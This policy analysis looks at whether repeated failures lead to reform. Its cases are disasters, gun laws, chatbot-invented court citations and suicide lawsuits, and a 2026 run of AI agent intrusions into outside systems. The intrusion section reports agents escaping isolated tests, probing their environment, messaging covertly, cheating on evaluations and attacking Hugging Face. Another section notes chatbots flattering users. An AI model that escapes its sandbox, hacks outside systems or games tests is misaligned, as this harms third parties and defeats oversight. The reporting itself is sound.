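Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, tested whether governments that suffer more disasters do more to reduce the risk. They studied 85 countries, chosen for available data rather than for having reformed. They took 10,976 disaster events between 1970 and 2011 from an international database. To measure policy, they used progress reports under the Hyogo Framework, a United Nations plan adopted in 2005. In these reports, governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education.

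They compared each country's average score for 2007 to 2011 with its score for 2011 to 2015. Scores improved in 63 of the 85 countries, but they did not improve more in countries where the earlier years had brought more disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses than the country's long-term average. The relationships were very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Allowing for income, starting scores and the type of disaster made little difference.

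Worse disasters did not reliably lead to larger gains in a country's score. Japan's economic losses in the period, which included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, were 3.4 times its 30-year average, and its score did not change. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times its average, and its score rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain of any country. Swaziland gained the most, 1.55 points, although disasters had affected fewer people there than usual. In Uppsala University's press release *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Daniel Nohrstedt says the politics after a disaster need more attention.

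These results are the strongest evidence against a general rule that repeated disasters bring reform, but the study does not test the narrower claim about similar events, because it counts floods, epidemics, earthquakes and insect infestations together. It also measures each country against its own past, so a country with a flood every year and one with a flood every decade both score 1 if nothing unusual happens. The score therefore does not reflect experience that a government has built up over 50 years.

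Another problem is that the disasters and the starting scores come from the same years. If a government reformed in 2008 after a flood in 2007, the reform would raise its starting score and make its later progress look smaller. Eight years is also too short to capture reforms that take a decade. Governments scored their own progress, and Nohrstedt and colleagues note that officials in different countries may have interpreted the questions differently. The study found that four bad years for disasters did not predict more self-reported progress in the next four, but it does not show whether a long series of similar events changes the law.

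*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (2022), by the same group, examined city governments. The number and severity of disasters again had limited effects overall. But in countries with more capacity to act, cities that had suffered larger economic losses took more measures against the kind of disaster they had just experienced. This suggests that a city's ability to use what it has learned depends on wealth and competent government.

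Heidi Kreibich and colleagues (2022), in *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, compared 45 pairs of events, each made up of two floods or two droughts in the same area. When the second event was about as severe as the first, it generally did less damage, and better risk management helped to explain why. When the second was much more severe, it almost always did more damage, because it exceeded what levees and reservoirs could handle. A more severe second event did less damage in only two pairs, the floods in Barcelona and in the Danube region.

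These pairs are the best evidence that experiencing one event helps governments and residents prepare for similar ones. They also show that this learning is limited, since people tend to build for a disaster like the last one. The study measured damage, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from law and how much from households, engineers or better forecasts. The researchers could include only places with good records of both events, and those places are probably better governed than average.

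### Gun laws after mass shootings

Many hazards, such as guns, have organised defenders. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, 2020) compared American states over about 25 years. It covered every state and year, so it included the many shootings that led to no change. In the year after a mass shooting, state legislators introduced about 15 per cent more firearm bills. Each death in a mass shooting had about 80 times as much effect on the number of bills as a death in an ordinary gun homicide.

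In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. In states where Democrats controlled it, the researchers found no significant effect on the number of gun laws passed. They also found no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions. Mass shootings thus reliably put guns on the agenda, but their effect on the law depended on which party was in power, and the clearest change was the opposite of what gun-control campaigners wanted.

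The study's average can hide exceptions such as Connecticut, which passed much stricter gun laws in 2013, a few months after the killings at Sandy Hook school. The study also only measures effects within a year, so it would miss a campaign that succeeded after ten years and several shootings. Still, it challenges an assumption behind the claim that repetition builds allies. Each shooting gives supporters of gun control a reason to organise, but it does the same for people who think more citizens should be armed. Where the two sides disagree about the cause, as they have since Columbine, another similar event can strengthen both.

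## Repeated chatbot failures: invented court citations and harm to users

Repeated mass shootings have not settled American gun policy, partly because people disagree about what causes them. Chatbots, programs that use a language model to hold conversations, have failed repeatedly in two ways, and the cause is disputed in only one of them. Lawyers and people representing themselves have cited court cases that a chatbot made up, and anyone can prove the error by looking for the case. Families have also sued chatbot companies over suicides and delusions, and the companies dispute what caused the harm.

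### Why a language model makes up a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training data. An American case citation has a fixed form: two party names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of published opinions, a page, a court and a year. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, says in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that this format makes it easy for AI to fill in the template with a fake. Unless the chatbot also searches a legal database, it does not check whether a correctly formatted citation refers to a real decision.

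The way developers test models may make this worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". They suggest choosing a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the average score only if it is right more than nine times in ten.

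### From one notorious case to more than 2,300

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, records that when the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He objected most to the lawyers standing by the fake decisions after the court had questioned them.

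*Mata* was the first such case to attract wide attention, but courts in Western Australia and Maine had already seen invented authorities that spring. The software developer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would warn other professionals. Two years later, in a post linking to Charlotin's list, Willison (2025) called that hope naive.

Charlotin started the database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90 per cent of the decisions written that year. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

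Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. Most of the 1,492 American entries, 885, involve people without lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. A week later, a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) described a senior crown prosecutor who had cited a precedent that did not exist to the High Court.

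The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. But cases can take months to reach the database, so the third-quarter figure could still rise. The database held 712 cases at the end of 2025, but subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves about 940 from earlier years, so about a quarter of those were added late. Decisions also come months after the filings they concern, so any fall in 2026 partly reflects what lawyers and litigants did in 2025.

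### Fines, court rules and research tools

Courts can already punish lawyers for these filings under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires anyone who signs a brief to make a reasonable check of the law in it. Judges apply it very differently. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer in New York whose brief cited 60 cases, 14 of them nonexistent. He put fake citations in two more filings after the court challenged him. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees. That same month a judge in Brooklyn found that another lawyer had broken Rule 11 by citing an invented case, but imposed no sanction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026).

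Lawyers caught submitting invented citations usually pay little. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was about $110,000. Only 116 entries recorded a professional sanction.

New rules have been local. Days after the *Mata* citations made the news in 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the result. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule for its whole circuit but did not adopt it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule adopted that year that requires people to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

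Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a proposal to require everyone to attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite. The lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies of invented cases, so this would work only if the copies had to come from a court or a legal database.

Legal research companies have added AI tools that search real court opinions and have a model answer from the results. This makes a wholly invented case less likely, but the model can still misdescribe a real one. According to UNC Law Library, a 2025 study found that such tools made errors 17 to 33 per cent of the time. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that Charlotin reviewed the sellers' marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backed down, at least implicitly.

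Misdescribed real cases are harder to spot than invented ones. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent misrepresented real cases and 20 per cent were false quotations. If invented cases disappear, the other errors may get less scrutiny because the citations will look sound.

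### Fewer errors per use, or fewer uses

Nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI, so the database cannot give an error rate. Scientific papers are easier to measure because researchers can check every reference in a large collection. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and about 57 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) used a wider collection and a different method, and estimated at least 146,932 invented references in papers from 2025 alone. Both studies measure errors per paper, which can rise even while models improve if more scientists use them.

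UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports on a test of 20 language models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Researchers reran the original prompts for 50 behaviours that earlier papers had reported in language models. The newest models almost never cited academic sources that did not exist. The analysis appeared in a blog post and was not peer reviewed. Maxim Topaz, who led the biomedical audit, warned that fabricated references in papers had still increased, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

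Most likely, errors per request have fallen sharply, but until at least 2025 use grew enough to outweigh the improvement. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the recent decline in court cases. If he is right, developers have done more than judges to reduce the problem. Courts can punish the person who files a brief, but in such a case they have no authority over the company that made the chatbot. Their remedy therefore depends on someone catching the error every time, as the FAA's 2018 directive depended on 737 MAX pilots.

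### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided what part the chatbot had played in his death. By then, Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended conversations to under-18s.

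The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The same month, a Connecticut man killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had reportedly fed his paranoia, according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025). In November, plaintiffs filed seven more suits blaming ChatGPT for suicides and delusions. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced dozens of private suits by October 2026.

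The parents became advocates, as the families of the MAX victims had. Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate committee in September 2025. On 25 August that year, 44 state attorneys general from both parties had already written to AI companies about chatbots and children. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage over OpenAI, because it needed to settle its corporate restructuring with them. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media supplied tests and draft legislation.

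Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October, and Texas followed nine days later. The states rely largely on consumer-protection law, arguing that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. Texas wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to require OpenAI to get an independent evaluator's approval before releasing a new model in the state. It also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*.

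OpenAI has responded partly by changing its product, adding parental controls, software that estimates a user's age, and new training on sensitive conversations that drew on more than 170 mental health experts. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* also quotes the company's call for rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". When Texas cited Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT's safety alerts, OpenAI replied that some of the tests may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*.

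### How far anyone has established the cause

Investigators can usually read what the chatbot wrote, just as they can read a flight recorder, but they cannot tell from the logs what the person would have done without it. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents allege that it also kept discussing his plans with him. Both accounts can be accurate, and neither establishes whether he would have lived if he had not used ChatGPT.

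The Los Angeles Times' *‘People are getting hurt’* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 80,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Dozens of lawsuits therefore cannot show that using ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide, or that it is harmless. A chatbot could help many users and seriously harm a few, and the total number of suicides would hide both effects. Measuring the effects would require comparing similar people who do and do not use chatbots, probably with access to the companies' records.

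The evidence for a common mechanism is better. Misaligned bits' *Flatter Me* reports that a 2026 study led by Myra Cheng tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when users described harmful conduct. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. An agreeable chatbot whose safeguards weaken over weeks of use could plausibly reinforce both despair and delusion. In the retest of 50 model behaviours, newer models had almost stopped inventing references but were more likely to approve of users' preferences. That gives some reason for concern, although approving a preference is very different from encouraging self-harm.

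Some of the lawsuits concern shootings, which may not belong in the same series. Florida alleges that a gunman used ChatGPT to plan an attack at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online, according to CBN News' *FL Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Tells Children How to Harm Themselves*. If the complaint is right, ChatGPT failed by giving information to a dangerous person, and preventing that requires different safeguards from those that protect a lonely teenager.

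### Which failures produced binding rules

The lawsuits over deaths have led to more new law than the invented citations have, although the cause of the deaths is much less certain. In May 2025, seven months after Garcia sued, New York enacted a law on companion chatbots, which are designed for a continuing personal relationship. Since that November, operators have had to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. Inshe.tv, a Ukrainian news site, reports that New York has since barred chatbots from posing as human to children, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

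California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a similar law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to publish their procedures for preventing suicidal content, and to remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it before the Raines sued. Setzer's death therefore helped to produce a draft, and Raine's added pressure to pass it. Kingdon and Birkland would expect a series of accidents to work in that order. The day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, backed by Common Sense Media, that he thought might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

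The remedies only partly address the suspected cause. Reminders that a chatbot is not human may do little, because Character.AI already displayed such notices when Setzer was using it. The duty to respond to suicidal thinking more closely addresses what the families allege, but the laws let operators design much of the response themselves.

The federal government moved more slowly. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The inquiry collects information but does not itself impose a rule.

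Invented citations led to a binding order sooner than harm to users did, within days in Judge Starr's court, but the order applied to one courtroom. A statute was less necessary because Rule 11 already covered lawyers. There was also no equivalent of the bereaved parents, since most of the victims were opposing parties who lost some time and money, and annoyed judges. Legislatures can act before anyone has proved the cause of a particular death. Similarly, state attorneys general can seek penalties for misleading claims under consumer-protection law without showing that ChatGPT caused a suicide.

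Proof still affects what the rules require. Anyone can check a citation, so a court can require that check. Lawmakers who don't know which features of a chatbot harm users, or which users are at risk, have to choose between general duties and broad bans like the one Texas wants. The Texas complaint cites both kinds of failure, including professionals humiliated by false chatbot answers as well as the deaths. New York's and California's laws cannot pass the ten-year test until 2035.

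## AI agents breaking into outside systems in 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out tasks in many steps. In 2026, agents that several companies were testing or training broke into the computer systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part. No published account mentions an injury. What happened is easier to establish than in the chatbot lawsuits, because agents leave records of their actions and often of the reasoning text they generated. But most of those records belong to the companies whose agents broke in.

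### When the intrusions happened and when they became public

Some of the earliest intrusions were among the last to become public.

| Intrusion | When it happened | When the public learned whose agents were involved | What the agents were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Earlier in 2026 | 4 September | Tests |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 30 July | Misconfigured security tests |
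| RubyGems (OpenAI) | From 11 May | 11 September | Apparently training |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | September | A research task |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 to 16 July | 21 July | A security test with reduced safeguards |
| Training incident (OpenAI) | 20 September | By 25 September | Training |
| WorkOS (an outside researcher) | 25 to 30 October | November | A security test |

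On 11 May somebody began flooding RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with malicious packages, and it had to stop accepting new accounts for several days. The packages fetched already public information from British local government websites, which puzzled the specialists who examined them. Four months later the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed author.

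OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the site to reach the internet, but said they were doing "benign tasks", according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The claim that the agents also tried to steal users' credentials rests on the outside researchers' analysis. RubyGems found no evidence that any theft succeeded, and could not tell whether AI agents had made the packages.

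The same group had exposed the wiki incident a week earlier. Its researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents had turned the site into a message board and used it to cheat on tests. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the group exposed it and said such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

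An OpenAI agent got past the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports no sign that the agent reached patient records.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. Meta made a disclosure on 5 August and Google made one in September.

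In the WorkOS case, an AI security tool copied customers' contact details and parts of sales and support conversations from WorkOS, an American technology company. The tool belonged to a security researcher and was not part of a large AI company's own testing. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that WorkOS learned of the problem only after the copying had finished, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system. The researcher then came forward and said that the tool had left his test environment by accident and that he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed from his records that his tool was responsible, but nobody has explained publicly how it got out.

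Two later reports may describe ordinary hacking with better tools. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes agents that reached Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. In December, Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an agent that was trying to get its cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). If people directed those agents to attack, the events don't belong in a series about agents exceeding their tasks.

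### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack on it is the best documented of the intrusions, partly because OpenAI published a long account of it, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In July OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off some of the safeguards used in its public products and relied on keeping the agents off the internet. By 8 July agents had found a way onto it. They also left messages for one another on a shared server, although they were supposed to work separately. California's attorney general later alleged that about 1,200 agents used this message board and that about 700 of them took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face (Infobae, *OpenAI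 admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos*, 2026). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without naming OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day and announced the connection on 21 July.

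Several warnings had come earlier. Agents in training had begun leaving messages on the same server on 12 May, and one agent reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. California alleges that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June and that the company took the activity for part of the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the server. OpenAI blocked one route, rebuilt the server and resumed testing, but the people leading that response did not know what the earlier messages meant. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet on 8 July, the day it finished the rebuild. The FAA had similarly failed to connect its warnings before the 1974 Dulles crash.

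OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The agents' message board provides evidence for the second. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group.

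Some agents went on attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right answer. They had read about the test online and assumed in their reasoning that the grading program would also check how they got the answer, but OpenAI's version did not. The company also found that agents had probed the limits of their environment more and more often during an earlier training run, which had rewarded them for it. A more secure server would not have changed this habit.

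### How many there were

OpenAI's early statements suggested a smaller problem than its later ones did. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services, and said it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. It disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and another four in October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of those four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

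California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of those cases public. According to Inc. Russia, the state also claims that OpenAI privately notified dozens of organisations and that some intrusions exposed employees' personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. The gap suggests that the figures measure different things, perhaps single attempts in one case and whole episodes in the other.

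The growing total does not show that agents got worse during the autumn. OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face investigation to improve its monitoring and then searched its older records, so it was bound to find more cases. No one has published the number of agent runs in which an intrusion could have happened, so rates cannot be compared between companies or months.

### How alike they were

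The wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents meet the strict definition of a series. In each, OpenAI's agents used an outside service in a way its owners had not agreed to, to get or exchange information while working on a task. The outside researchers found that the RubyGems and wiki agents used the same retrieval methods and sought 49 of the same files.

Anthropic's first three cases came from misconfigured tests, which suggests a different cause. In a misconfigured hacking test, an agent may attack a real organisation while doing roughly what it was told. Checking the setup would prevent that, but it would not stop an agent from breaking out of a correctly configured test. Some of the misconfigured tests involved the same contractor, so a few cases at different companies may share one ordinary source of error. It is unclear which group the WorkOS case belongs to, because nobody has explained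 how the tool escaped.

The training incident of 20 September is probably the most informative, although it did little known damage. On 26 August OpenAI had said it was isolating its test environments better and further restricting internet access. Less than four weeks later, an agent from an internal model escaped during a training session. It is unclear how many of the new safeguards were in place by then, but the incident suggested that the first repairs had not been enough. The Ethiopian crash had similarly suggested that the FAA's directive to 737 MAX pilots was not enough.

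The intrusions had fairly similar outcomes, which were mild compared with the aviation accidents. RubyGems lost several days of new sign-ups, WorkOS lost customer data, and Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs, according to California. As with the early mid-air collisions of small aircraft, most people could ignore each intrusion on its own.

Both sides in California's lawsuit against OpenAI describe a series of incidents but disagree about its cause. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures give that reply some support, but they do not excuse OpenAI's own decision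 to resume testing in July.

### What the companies did

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", meaning an accident short of catastrophe that could prompt action against a larger danger. It withdrew the main model involved and delayed its largest training runs. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, records a two-week halt in August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped its outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

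After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI announced a second pause, covering training and evaluation of its most advanced models. California alleges that the pause lasted five days and that the work had resumed by 1 October. Five days is enough time to close a particular security gap but hardly enough to retrain a model, and OpenAI had itself traced part of the summer's problems to training.

OpenAI also began to report incidents more regularly. It promised a disclosure framework after the wiki story broke, and the September batch contained the first reports under it (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally as well (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Other companies can learn from that process only what OpenAI chooses to share,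 as with United Airlines' programme of 1974.

In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine monitoring and behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

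### The accord, the hearing and the bills

By September two Anthropic researchers had warned publicly that rapidly improving AI could lead to human extinction, and more members of Congress were asking for rules. The White House preferred a voluntary commitment. On 29 September executives of AI companies met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it as one reason for admitting the outside assessors.

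The next day Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he argued that an agent is a product and that its makers should pay if they design it recklessly. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of Apollo Research, wanted Congress to require evaluators inside the companies and to make the companies preserve their agents' reasoning records. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought consumer-protection and injury law could already apply to the companies. He thought criminal law would be harder to apply, because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote for people. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which an injured party does not have to prove carelessness.

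Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill is a direct response to the intrusions. Hawley also has a bill with Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, that would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI. Other proposals include an AI Kill Switch Act and several requirements to report incidents.

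The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and others introduced on 23 July, is the bill that has received the most work. It would require the largest developers to publish information about risks, undergo independent audits and report serious safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which state legislators were already criticising in June. The attack may have helped the bill along, but its sponsors had the remedy before the attack happened.

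By 17 September, eleven AI bills had passed committee in the House, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Much of the dispute over the FRONTIER Act concerns state law. The original text would stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

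### Who wants binding rules and who does not

Supporters of binding rules include people who usually disagree. Hawley wants companies to bear the cost of the harm they cause. Bonta similarly argues that users and outside platforms should not have to pay to contain a developer's agents. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, argued that voluntary commitments could turn out to be "empty declarations". Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reporting and for government power to stop the release of catastrophically risky models.

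Several of these advocates were active before the intrusions became known. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had proposed a law requiring large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia and 202 other state legislators opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act. He has since won a state Senate seat and plans to reintroduce his bill.

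Opponents give two main reasons. Trump and most Republicans at Hawley's hearing fear that regulation would let China overtake the United States. The technology industry objects mainly to having many sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel in December that conflicting state requirements weigh most on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act is a poor example of this problem because it covers only companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few small businesses could afford. OpenAI is harder to classify because it says it wants federal legislation that raises safety standards, but it objects to a lawsuit that singles it out.

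The coalition has no equivalent of the bereaved families who kept up the pressure after the 737 MAX and Washington accidents. The main victims are technology companies, and some have reasons to stay on good terms with the AI laboratories. Within days of the attack, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. But in November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus that plans to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions. Reformers have usually needed a standing group like this between accidents, but the caucus is too new to know whether it will last.

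The November elections may matter more for safety reform than any of the intrusions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Data centres raise local complaints unrelated to runaway agents. If Congress passes an AI law in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of the incidents from that of the new majority.

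### What binds anyone in December 2026

None of these bills has become law, and the company pauses and the accord were voluntary. House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill still pending then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

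State law already places some requirements on AI developers, but most of it was not a response to the intrusions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. As passed, it counted loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if somebody died or was injured, although it also covered some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Many of the 2026 intrusions may therefore have fallen outside that definition. Illinois enacted its AI law, SB 315, on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the law cannot have been a response to it.

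California adopted further AI laws in September, when the intrusions were in the news, but the intrusions may have influenced even these laws less than the dates suggest. The state's legislature normally considers bills introduced in the winter. In election years it finishes its work at the end of August, and the wiki and RubyGems stories broke after that.

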